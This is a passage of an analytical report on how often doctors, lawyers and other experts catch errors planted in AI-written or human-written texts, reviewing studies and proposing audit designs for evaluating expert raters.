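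General quality ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of check. AI-written notes scored well for organisation and thoroughness, but O'Kane and colleagues found that these scores did not consistently agree with clinical safety. A rater may give a tidy, complete-looking note 5 out of 5 without comparing it with what the patient said. Human-written notes are not a gold standard either, since clinicians left out more than the AI did in direct comparisons.

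### The task or the errors?

| Task | Study | Doctors | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching radiology reports | Gertz and colleagues | Radiologists at three levels of seniority | Errors found | 80.0% to 89.3% |
| Searching clinical notes | Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 | Right sentence identified | About 66% for each doctor |
| Editing draft replies | Biro and colleagues | 20 | Error corrected before sending | 25% to 35% for each error |
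| Diagnosing with optional advice | Qazi and colleagues | 44 | Quality of the diagnosis | 14.0 points lower with flawed advice |

The last row can't be compared with the others because it contains no detection rate. Detection rates for searching and editing differ by roughly 30 to 65 percentage points. Within each study, the type of error made less difference. Doctor 1 flagged 72% to 83% of the errors in each of five medical categories. Doctor 2 flagged 69% to 82% in four of them and 43% in the fifth, wrongly named infectious organisms, which seems to have had only seven notes. The four rates in Biro and colleagues' study are within ten percentage points of one another.

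On these figures, detection seems to depend more on the task than on which errors were planted. But the spread within a study understates how much the choice of errors can affect detection, because each team chose its own, and errors from the same team tend to be similarly difficult. Peer reviewers at the medical journals, for instance, all had much the same task, yet their detection rates ranged from 8% to 33%.

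The misspelled drug name is the best clue that the task itself affects how many errors doctors catch. At least 13 of 20 physicians left it in a draft, even though correcting it took little more than attention and familiarity with the drug's name. Gertz and colleagues also planted spelling mistakes, and their readers caught at least 80% of the errors of all types combined. The physicians would probably have missed the drug name less often if someone had asked them to proofread. But some may have noticed it and left it because it seemed harmless. Biro and colleagues counted only corrections, so the gap between the studies in what doctors noticed may be smaller than the gap in what they fixed.

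Doctors searching for errors have to check whether each sentence is true, whereas doctors editing a reply mainly have to decide whether it is acceptable, and a polite, fluent draft usually looks acceptable. The share of texts with errors probably adds to the difference, since only four of the 18 drafts contained errors, while nearly all the notes that the two *MEDEC* doctors saw seem to have contained one.

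All of the studies in the table took place outside ordinary care, and results from real consultations can differ. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. Software did little better than chance at telling these doctors' clinical notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They took this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the AI wrote. However, the researchers planted no errors. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly sound, doctors who copied them could have written very similar notes to doctors who thought for themselves.

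An experiment could separate the effect of the task from that of the errors by giving doctors the same texts for different purposes. For example, the auditor could randomly assign doctors to four groups and give them all the answer that tells a patient on warfarin to add ibuprofen. The first group would search the answer for errors and then correct any they found, the second would edit it as a reply to the patient, and the third would write their own reply with the answer available as advice. The auditor could then count how many of the final texts still recommend ibuprofen. The fourth group would rate the answer from 1 to 5 or compare it with the original. None of the studies in the table included this last task, which is the one that produces preference labels.

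## How often lawyers catch planted errors

There is very little direct evidence on lawyers. In the one experiment that comes close to a planted-error audit, 53 law-firm partners caught about two thirds of the spelling, writing and factual errors planted in a research memo. No published study seems to have planted errors in AI-written legal answers and counted how many of them practising lawyers catch. Court records, tests of AI systems and studies of students help explain why errors get past lawyers, but don't show how often this happens.

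### A memo with 22 errors

In 2014 the consulting firm Nextions tested whether partners judge the same writing more harshly when they think a Black lawyer wrote it. With help from five partners, it drafted a memo on trade secrets in internet start-ups, supposedly by a junior lawyer named Thomas Meyer, and planted 22 errors. Nextions told some partners that Meyer was African American and the others that he was white. It sent the memo to 60 partners at 22 firms, and 53 completed the task, according to ABA Journal's *Partners in study gave legal memo a lower rating*. Peacock, in *Confirmation Bias Against Black Associates Shown in Memo Study*, gives the average number of errors they found:

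| Type of planted error | Author described as white (29 partners) | Author described as African American (24 partners) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar (7 errors) | 2.9 (41%) | 5.8 (83%) |
| Technical writing (6 errors) | 4.1 (68%) | 4.9 (82%) |
| Fact (5 errors) | 3.2 (64%) | 3.9 (78%) |

Across these 18 errors, the detection rate was 57% in one group and 81% in the other. Peacock gives no figures for the other four errors, which were in the analysis and would reveal the most about legal skill.

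The partners did much better than the peer reviewers at medical journals, but they had an easier task. According to JD Journal's *Law Firm Partners Are Unknowingly Racist* (2015), Nextions asked them to edit the memo for factual, technical and substantive errors, and attached the research materials it was based on. This was closer to the task of the radiologists who searched reports for mistakes.

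The partners who missed most of the spelling and grammar errors in the supposedly white author's memo probably knew enough to find them. They either read less closely or didn't mark the errors they saw. If Nextions assigned partners to the two groups at random, chance would rarely produce a gap of 2.9 out of seven spelling and grammar errors, even if partners varied as much as possible in how many they found. The gap of 0.7 factual errors could be due to chance.

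Partners may also have been more willing to criticise. Without being asked about formatting, they made 29 formatting suggestions on the memo by the supposedly African American author and 11 on the other. Because there was no error-free control memo, the experiment can't show whether partners read more closely or just complained more readily.

The partners gave the supposedly white author's memo an average of 4.1 out of 5, and the other 3.2. In a passage quoted in Turtle Talk's *New Study on Racial Bias in Legal Writing*, Nextions concludes that the bias affected only the search for errors and that the ratings fairly reflected what partners found. But a partner who had already formed a low opinion of the author may have searched harder because of it. The partners whose ratings averaged 4.1 also found about ten errors on average, so a developer who bought these ratings and saw only the scores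 would have thought the memo was good work.

### Contracts and other documents

Most other legal experiments either use lawyers' own judgments as the answer key or test only AI systems. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) compared how well junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and AI models judged whether contracts met a set of standards. Senior lawyers provided the answer key, so it left out any defect they overlooked.

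*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) describes a dataset of contracts with planted contradictions, either between two clauses or between a clause and the law. A legal expert approved the categories of contradiction, and three specialists in language software then checked a quarter of the contradictions and accepted 98.58% of them. Such specialists can confirm that two clauses conflict, but a lawyer should confirm any conflict with the law. Although the dataset is for testing AI models, an auditor could give some of the contracts to lawyers after that check.

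*An Uncommon Task* (2022) describes a 2009 exercise in which law students and professional attorney reviewers labelled documents used to train and validate search software. The people who adjudicated the labels said they were jolted by "flagrant errors" in them. The exercise had no planted errors, so it doesn't show what share of their own mistakes the reviewers would have caught on a second look.

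*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) reports a study in which 75 lawyers and law students rated the correctness and language of documents labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The study measured how the label affected their ratings, not how many errors they caught. An auditor should still tell every group the same thing about who wrote a text, because the supposed author made such a difference in the memo experiment.

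### Failing to look and failing to know

A lawyer can catch a nonexistent case by searching a legal database for it, which takes almost no legal knowledge. A misstated holding (the point of law that a court decided) is harder to catch, because a search will only confirm that the case exists. The lawyer has to open the opinion, find the relevant passage and understand it.

A lawyer who approves an answer that cites an invented case usually didn't look the case up, so the miss is weak evidence of how well she knows the law. If she approves a misstated holding, she may not have opened the opinion, or she may have read it and misunderstood it. An auditor can't tell which from her rating alone.

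Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) thought misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool could give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case that did not say what the tool claimed.

Errors in citations can also escape a panel of experts at first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models wrote judgments for a Polish exam that qualifies people to sit on an appeal board. Some of the judgments cited nonexistent statutes or real provisions that were irrelevant to the point at issue. The judgments initially seemed legally valid to the jury, but it eventually gave every model zero for its use of legal provisions. The jury evidently knew enough to find the errors once it examined the provisions.

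Lawyers sometimes lack knowledge about the tool itself. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in early cases over false citations repeatedly told courts that they did not know AI could fabricate information, or that they had thought it was like a curated legal database. A lawyer who believes that every case comes from a database has little reason to check whether it exists.

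*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that if a draft leaves out a controlling authority, meaning a decision the court must follow, the only way to discover this is to redo the research. This is probably true for most lawyers on most questions, but a specialist who already knows the decision could notice that it is missing.

### A dataset of false citations

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) presents the largest set of planted legal citation errors described here. The Princeton team took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI to write briefs, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They added 300 AI-written statements of what real cases had held, checked them all against the commercial database Westlaw, and found only 42 correct. The 1,300 entries therefore include both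 planted and natural errors.

They used it to test AI systems, not lawyers. The best was OpenAI's GPT-5, working as an agent that could search the web and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. The table shows how the researchers planted each type of error and GPT-5's recall, which is another name for the detection rate. The recall figures come from the first version of the study, published in May 2026, and from the team's summary, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

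| Error | How the researchers planted it | What exposes it | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Changed the volume, series or page number to an implausible one | A database search | 100% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped the name or the reference with that of another real case | A database search | 97.1% |
| Wrong page reference | Changed the page cited, such as 514 to 511 | The opinion with its official page numbers | 18.2% |
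| Misquotation | Had an AI model replace one or two words with synonyms | The text of the opinion | 82.6% |
| Misstated holding | Had an AI model change the holding to something false but plausible | Reading and understanding the opinion | 84.0% |

When the researchers planted a nonexistent case or a wrong case name, they changed every mention of the citation in the brief so that a mismatch wouldn't reveal the error.

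GPT-5's overall recall was 82.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute its poor result on page references to the lack of official page numbers in many free collections of opinions. A revised version from June reports recall of 84.4% overall and 52.8% for page references. Recall rose to 95.2% for misquotations and was almost unchanged, at 83.2%, for misstated holdings. Both versions tested GPT-5, so the higher figure for page references probably comes from changes in the test or its scoring, or from chance. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

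The model also missed some errors because it didn't check the citations. Without the search tools, GPT-5's overall recall was 63.1%, about 20 percentage points lower than with them. The researchers limited the agent to 30 steps per excerpt, and in the three error types they examined, a quarter of its misses occurred because it ran out of steps before checking every citation. A lawyer with a deadline may similarly miss errors by running out of time to check them all.

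High recall came with many false alarms. In the first version, only 47.6% of the passages GPT-5 flagged matched an error in the answer key. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% of the correct citations that were missing from CourtListener, and Qwen3.5, a weaker model, flagged 65.9% of them. A lawyer who checks citations only in a free database could make the same mistake, so an auditor should confirm that the raters' database contains every genuine case in the audit.

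The agent also found more than ten citation errors in briefs to federal appeals courts that nobody had planted and that human authors had missed. One brief gave "216 F.3d 659" for a case at "276 F.3d 659", and another quoted "jurisdiction over" where the opinion had "jurisdiction of".

### What court records reveal

Liu and colleagues identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. The people who filed them did not catch the errors, but not all of them were lawyers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used a database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin and found 114 US cases up to October 2025 involving lawyers or their staff and 160 involving people who represented themselves. The database includes false quotations and misrepresented cases as well as fabricated cases.

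About 90% of the law firms in Pfefferkorn's sample had 25 lawyers or fewer, but small firms also make up much of the profession. To tell whether they check less carefully than large firms, one would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each group submits.

Court records can't give a detection rate because they leave out the errors that lawyers catch before filing. If 1,000 filings contain citations fabricated by AI, lawyers could have caught the problem in half of 2,000 drafts or in 99% of 100,000 drafts, and the court records would look the same. Records also leave out errors that opponents and judges never noticed, so more filings contain fabricated citations than the records show.

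Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that Charlotin's worldwide list had passed 1,400 cases in 2026 and its growth had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. This trend is just as hard to interpret, because lawyers may be checking more, but AI tools may also be producing fewer fake cases, or judges may be writing about fewer of them.

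Individual cases still show that knowing about the problem isn't enough to prevent it. One Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat his use of a made-up precedent, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Liu and colleagues note that some lawyers have told courts they had too little time to check. Some people without lawyers may be unable to check because they lack access to a commercial database.

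Judges also miss errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion after a lawyer pointed out in a letter that it contained false quotations and misstated case outcomes, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

### When users stop checking

Armin Alimardani studied how law students at the University of Wollongong in Australia used AI in an assignment on self-driving vehicles. He encouraged them to use it, trained them to verify its output and asked them to describe how they had used it. Of the 72 students in the course, 28 let him include their work. He reported in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, that entirely fabricated sources were rare, but students more often cited real sources for claims they did not support. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The figure in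 the source applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

Alimardani suggests that the students experienced "verification drift", in which they began cautiously but came to trust the text and checked less as they read more of its polished and mostly accurate prose. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how much each student checked at the beginning and end. Some students may never have checked much. The 28 who took part may also have differed from the 44 who did not.

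His own experience as a marker is better evidence about expert raters. He overlooked several errors in the assignments until he spent several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source. His legal knowledge was presumably much the same both times, so he had missed the errors mainly because he hadn't looked closely enough. He is only one marker, and he doesn't say how many errors he missed.

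John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked 380 law students in India how often they verified AI-generated citations, but did not test whether they would catch a false one. Students who reported encountering fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who reported none. Bad experiences may teach students to check, but students who check more will also discover more fabrications, and those who never check may have encountered many without knowing it.

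### An audit that would fill the gap

An audit should show whether lawyers miss errors because they didn't check or because they lacked the knowledge to spot them. An auditor could recruit practising lawyers and give each one 30 short AI-written answers to questions in their own field. Six answers would each contain one planted error: two nonexistent cases, two misstated holdings and two missing controlling authorities. The lawyers would rate every answer from 1 to 5 and list any serious error they found. The auditor would use many different errors of each type across the group of lawyers, and have other lawyers check every citation in the 24 answers without planted errors.

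The auditor would randomly assign the lawyers to three groups:

- The first group has no database and has to rely on memory and suspicion.
- The second has a legal database and the instructions that raters normally receive.
- The third has the same database, with each cited opinion already open beside the answer, and has to check every citation. Where a case does not exist, these lawyers see the failed search.

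Suppose the second group catches 40% of the misstated holdings and the third catches 85%. Lawyers in the second group then miss about 45% of the errors because they don't check as thoroughly as they could. They miss the other 15% because they would misunderstand the opinion or read it carelessly even with it in front of them. The buyer of the ratings could fix most of the problem by paying for more checking, and might not need better lawyers.

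The database should record which opinions each lawyer in the second group opens. If a lawyer approves the misstated holding without opening the case, the auditor can classify the miss as a failure to look. If she reads the relevant passage and still approves the answer, the miss is more likely a failure to understand. The third group probably would not be much better at catching missing authorities, because the cited opinions may not mention the missing one. If lawyers in the first group recognised many of these omissions from memory, that would count against the claim in *From Process to Evidence* that only repeating the research can reveal them.

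If responses from the same lawyer have a correlation of 0.2, an audit with 20 lawyers in each group would measure a 60% detection rate for each type of error with a 95% interval of about ±17 percentage points. With 80 lawyers in each group, the interval would be about ±8 points. At ten minutes per answer, 240 lawyers would spend 1,200 hours in total on the audit, which may be one reason nobody seems to have run one.

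## Experts and laypeople on the same errors

When researchers have given experts and people with less training the same material, the experts have caught more errors. But these studies mostly compared experts with students or less specialised colleagues. No published study seems to have planted errors in AI-written answers and given them to both professionals and members of the public. The gap also depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants, so a claim that experts are "twice as good" means little without a description of the errors.

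### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a pharmacist reads the warfarin answer at work with a formulary open, and a layperson recruited online gets two minutes and no references. The pharmacist catches the ibuprofen error and the layperson misses it. Training may explain the difference, but so may the formulary or the extra time. A search for the two drug names together quickly turns up a warning, so a layperson with a browser might have caught the error too.

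To measure what expertise adds, the auditor has to give both groups the same texts, instructions, references and time. The time limit should be long enough for laypeople, who usually need longer to read technical prose. Both groups should also see the same share of texts with errors, since people miss a higher proportion of errors when errors are rare.

A developer deciding whom to hire may reasonably prefer to test each group under its actual working conditions. The result then reflects pay, time and tools as well as training, so the developer can't attribute it to training alone.

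The auditor also has to count false alarms by experts and laypeople on the same error-free control texts, because the two groups may be strict in different ways. A layperson may mark down medical prose that confuses her, while a specialist may object to simplifications that are safe for patients. Neither group's opinions should determine what counts as an error.

### More and less experienced radiologists

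For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The suggested grade was right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct grade.

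| Radiologists | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a difference of less than three percentage points when the suggestion was right, but the gap between the least and most experienced radiologists was about 26 points when it was wrong. A test that used only correct suggestions would therefore have shown little effect of experience.

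The very experienced radiologists did at least as well as the others when the suggestion was right, so their advantage did not come from rejecting more suggestions of every kind. Inexperienced radiologists were also more easily swayed when the supposed AI gave too high a grade. In those cases, the researchers' measure of bias towards its suggestion averaged 4.0 among the inexperienced and 1.2 among the very experienced.

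The 19.8% may understate how often inexperienced radiologists noticed that a suggestion was wrong, because those who rejected it but chose another incorrect grade were also scored as wrong. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the figures don't show how many of the 12 images they would have misjudged without one.

*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that no patient depended on the readings. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a real clinic. The comparison between groups is more reliable, since all of them worked under the same conditions. But everyone in the study was a radiologist, so the gap shows the effect of experience among specialists and can't show the effect of specialist training.

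### Radiologists and other physicians

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. All participants used the same image viewer to examine the same eight X-rays, and each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose two of the eight X-rays and gave them wrong diagnoses with plausible supporting findings. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

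The researchers scored any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong, so the result is a detection rate. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted both. The remaining 44% must have rejected one, so the radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong diagnoses overall. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both, so they rejected about 38% overall.

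A false alarm here is a correct diagnosis that a physician rejected. Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists did 40.1% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 37.5% better. If these are percentage points, which fits the study's regression results, the false alarm rates were about 10% for radiologists and 25% for the other physicians.

| Group | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Correct diagnoses rejected | d' | c |
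|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 38% | 25% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The radiologists outperformed the other physicians by more than the moderate gap in detection rates suggests. The other physicians rejected a quarter of the correct diagnoses, so they may have caught many of the wrong ones out of general doubt. If they had rejected correct diagnoses as rarely as the radiologists did, signal detection theory implies that they would have caught fewer than one in five of the wrong ones.

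The physicians also rated the advice on scales from 1 to 7. Radiologists rated wrong advice about 1.0 point lower than correct advice, while the less specialised physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. A developer who bought ratings from the less specialised physicians would barely see the errors in those ratings, even though these physicians rejected more than a third of the wrong diagnoses.

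The radiologists' decisions also didn't always match their ratings. They rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI system rather than a colleague, but they followed it about as often. An auditor who compares one group's ratings with the other group's decisions could therefore find a gap that has nothing to do with expertise.

This comparison is fair by most of the standards above, but the conditions were undemanding. Physicians expected to spend 10 to 15 minutes on all eight cases and received a raffle entry as compensation. The radiologists also averaged more years of experience (7.2, compared with 3.8 in internal medicine and 6.0 in emergency medicine), so specialist training may not explain the whole gap.

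In a follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave only correct advice to radiologists and to internal and emergency physicians, sometimes with marks on the X-ray to show where the abnormality was. The marks raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

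If an auditor had given the marks only to the less specialised physicians, radiology training would have seemed to add nothing. But the follow-up contained no wrong advice, so a physician who agreed with everything would have scored 100%. It measured only false alarms, in which physicians reject correct advice, and the same marks might make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

### Mathematicians and students

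The widest gap is in mathematics. Inglis and Alcock gave six short arguments to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students, with no time limit, and asked whether each was a valid proof. Three contained clear mistakes. All 12 mathematicians rejected all three, while the students rejected them in 26 of 54 judgments (48%).

One of the three arguments was meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It relied on the claim that any number with this remainder must have a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, because it leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument. They had all done well in mathematics at school and completed two semesters of courses with proofs, so they certainly knew enough arithmetic to check the claim. They evidently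 did not think to test it on a small number, or did not notice that it needed testing.

False alarms are harder to count because the other three arguments were open to dispute. An earlier study had presented one of them as the genuine proof in its set, but 5 of the 12 mathematicians and 7 of the 18 students rejected it. Some mathematicians objected to its style. If it is valid, the two groups raised false alarms at almost the same rate (42% and 39%), so the mathematicians' perfect score on the flawed arguments did not come simply from rejecting more arguments.

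The students rejected the three disputed arguments 52% of the time and the clearly flawed ones 48% of the time. On this small set, their verdicts were almost no help in identifying which arguments were wrong. Their total reading time did not differ significantly from the mathematicians', so haste is an unlikely explanation.

These students knew far more mathematics than most people. Their answers were close to guessing, so members of the public might do no worse at spotting the flaws, but many would be unable to follow the arguments at all. An auditor who includes laypeople should let them answer "I can't tell", or the results will mix guesses with judgments.

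### Laypeople rating medical and legal advice

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 medical questions from an online forum where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. In one experiment, 96 laypeople then each rated ten randomly chosen answers without knowing their source.

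The laypeople called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the less accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. If calling an answer invalid counts as flagging an error, they flagged 13% of the less accurate AI answers and 5% of the accurate ones. They also said they were about as willing to follow the less accurate advice (3.85 out of 5) as the accurate advice (4.00).

The errors had not been planted, so there was no independent record of what was wrong with each answer, and the study used the physicians' ratings as the standard. It can therefore show that laypeople approved of answers that physicians doubted, but not how many errors the physicians missed.

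The answer key was also rather loose. An answer went into the low-accuracy group if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so a layperson who called it valid may not have missed anything serious.

The physicians' opinion of the AI seems to have affected the key as well. Three of the four who had sorted the AI answers also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which were which, and judged the AI's to be much less accurate. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole discrepancy, but the first group may have put some answers in the low-accuracy group partly because they knew an AI had written them.

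The 81% for doctors' answers does not measure false alarms either. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, an article on the study's publication in *NEJM AI*, notes that doctors on such forums usually volunteer their answers and may aim to be useful more than thorough. The laypeople also found those answers harder to understand than the accurate AI answers (3.97 versus 4.58 out of 5), so they may have rejected some for being unclear.

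The closest study in law, *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025), measured willingness to act on advice rather than detection of errors. People in the UK read advice on 18 legal problems, written either by a lawyer or by ChatGPT. Those who did not know the source were slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice (7.23 on a 9-point scale, compared with 6.74 for the lawyers'), and a second experiment found the same preference. People who knew the source showed no clear preference.

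In a third experiment, participants could tell lawyers' advice from ChatGPT's slightly better than chance. Given one text of each kind, they would on average have identified the lawyer's about 59% of the time. Schneiders and colleagues planted no errors and had no lawyers rate the advice, so the preference for ChatGPT does not show that laypeople overlooked legal mistakes.

### How the mix of errors changes the gap

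Suppose an audit contains ten errors that take professional knowledge to catch, such as missed contraindications, and ten internal contradictions, such as an answer that gives two different doses. Both groups have the same tools and raise false alarms equally often. On average, they catch this many errors:

| Type of error | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (10 errors) | 7 | 1 |
| Internal contradiction (10 errors) | 5 | 5 |
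| Both (20 errors) | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) |

The experts catch twice as many errors as the laypeople overall, but only because they catch more of the knowledge errors. Both groups catch the same number of contradictions, so a developer would gain nothing by paying experts to find those.

The auditor could have produced a very different gap with the same people by changing the mix of errors. With 18 contradictions and two knowledge errors, the experts would catch 52% and the laypeople 46%, a gap of 6 percentage points. With 18 knowledge errors and two contradictions, they would catch 68% and 14%, a gap of 54 points. The pooled figure describes ordinary work only if the mix of errors matches the mix that raters meet there. Otherwise the auditor should report each type separately.

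A statistical model can test whether the gap really differs between types. It extends the random-effects model for single groups:

log[p / (1 − p)] = m + a × E + b × K + g × E × K + u(i) + v(j)

Here p is the probability that a rater catches an error. E is 1 for an expert and 0 for a layperson, and K is 1 for a knowledge error and 0 for a contradiction. The terms u(i) and v(j) again allow for differences among raters and among errors. The coefficient a is the experts' advantage on contradictions, and g is how much larger that advantage is on knowledge errors.

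If u and v are left at zero in the example, then m and a are both 0, b is about −2.2 and g is about 3.0. A model without g would give a single average advantage for experts, with no estimate of how that advantage differs between the types.

Estimating g takes more data than estimating the overall gap. If the table came from one expert and one layperson, their equal scores on the contradictions would be compatible with a true difference of nearly 40 percentage points in either direction.

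The equal scores are also an assumption. Laypeople may well match doctors at noticing that two doses conflict, but the students' results suggest that this may not hold for every error that needs no specialist facts. Refuting the false step about remainders takes only school arithmetic, yet the mathematicians did far better than the students. The auditor should pilot each type of error on both groups before deciding that finding it "only takes attention".

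### What expertise changes

Experts may catch more errors than laypeople because they know more about the subject. They may also have learned where to look and what to question. The difference matters for improving cheaper raters, because directing people's attention is easier than giving them a medical education.

Inglis and Alcock's eye-movement recordings support the idea that experts read differently. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, while mathematicians spent 45% and gave more time to the words connecting the formulas. The mathematicians' eyes also moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly between neighbouring lines, as one would expect if they were checking whether each line follows from the one before. In the argument about primes, mathematicians looked back more often at steps that needed a justification than at other steps, and this difference was about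 three times as large as the students'.

These recordings don't prove that the reading pattern caused the better results. A student could look back at the false step repeatedly and still not think of the number 9. Telling people to check an argument also may not change how they read it. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (2018), Panse, Alcock and Inglis recorded experts and novices reading proofs under two sets of instructions, and found that the instructions made a negligible difference to how they read.

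Training might do more. Inglis and Alcock cite research in which a brief lesson on explaining a text to oneself raised readers' comprehension scores by 30%, but the researchers did not count how many errors the readers caught.

Experts can also miss errors they know enough to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their knowledge of cancer was the same in both conditions, so they must have searched differently or deferred to the AI. The law partners who overlooked most of the spelling mistakes in a memo attributed to a white author are a similar case.

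But attention can't replace knowledge when the error is factual, as in the warfarin answer, and experts often need both. Two of the X-rays used by Gaube and colleagues in 2021 tested whether physicians would check behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss disease. Wrong advice was especially harmful in these two cases. To reject it, a physician had to know about these blind spots, look there, and recognise what she saw.

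On this evidence, knowledge probably limits which errors a rater can catch, and attention affects how many of those she catches. Experts can catch more errors than laypeople, but an inattentive expert may still do worse than a careful layperson on errors that both could catch.

An auditor can estimate how often raters miss an error because they overlook the sentence, and how often because they can't tell it is wrong, by highlighting one sentence in half of the texts and asking whether it is correct. In altered texts, the highlighted sentence is the one with the planted error. Clean controls need highlights too, or raters could infer that any highlighted sentence is wrong. Suppose experts catch 60% of the errors without highlights and 90% with them, while laypeople go from 30% to 45%. Laypeople then miss most of the errors even when looking at them, and better instructions would help them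 little. If laypeople instead rise to 85%, they mainly needed to know where to look, and software that points to doubtful sentences might close much of the gap for less than the cost of hiring experts.

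## Whether catching planted errors predicts catching natural ones

No published study seems to have scored the same doctors, lawyers or scientists on both planted and natural errors, so it is not known how well an audit predicts what they catch in ordinary work. Raters may catch both kinds of error at the same rate, and the raters who catch more planted errors may also catch more natural ones, but either can be true without the other.

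Three made-up doctors show the difference:

| | Planted errors caught | Natural errors caught, if only the ranking carries over | Natural errors caught, if only the average carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Doctor B | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Doctor C | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 60% |

If only the ranking carries over from planted errors to natural ones, the audit correctly identifies A as the best doctor but reports twice everyone's real detection rate. If only the average carries over, the audit gets the group's rate right, but the doctor it ranks first is the worst at catching natural errors. An employer deciding which doctors to keep needs the ranking, while a developer estimating how many errors remain in its data needs the rate.

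### Estimating how many natural errors remain

Error seeding, the software method from which these audits descend, depends on the first claim. Let S be the number of planted errors and s the number that raters catch. Let N be the unknown number of natural errors in the same texts and n the number of those that raters catch. If raters catch both kinds at the same rate, then n/N is about equal to s/S, and rearranging gives:

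N = n × S / s

If raters catch 12 of 20 planted errors and 9 natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is 9 × 20 / 12 = 15, of which 6 remain uncaught. The teaching notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* give a larger example, in which testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 original ones. The estimate is 300 original faults, so 81 are still in the program, along with 27 seeded faults that also have to be removed.

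Now suppose that raters catch natural errors only half as often as planted ones. Their detection rate for natural errors is then 30%, so the 9 they caught imply a total of 30, and 21 remain uncaught rather than the 6 implied by equal rates. The auditor has the same data in both cases (S = 20 errors planted, s = 12 of those caught, and n = 9 natural errors caught) and so cannot tell which is true. If r is the detection rate for natural errors divided by the rate for planted ones, the total number of natural errors is N = n × S / (r × s). The simpler formula, without r, assumes that r is 1.

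The estimate is also imprecise in a small audit. Catching 12 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a long-run detection rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which would put the number of natural errors between about 12 and 23 even if r were exactly 1. False alarms inflate the estimate. If three of the nine reported natural errors are actually correct passages, the estimate falls from 15 to 10, so someone has to confirm each reported error before counting it.

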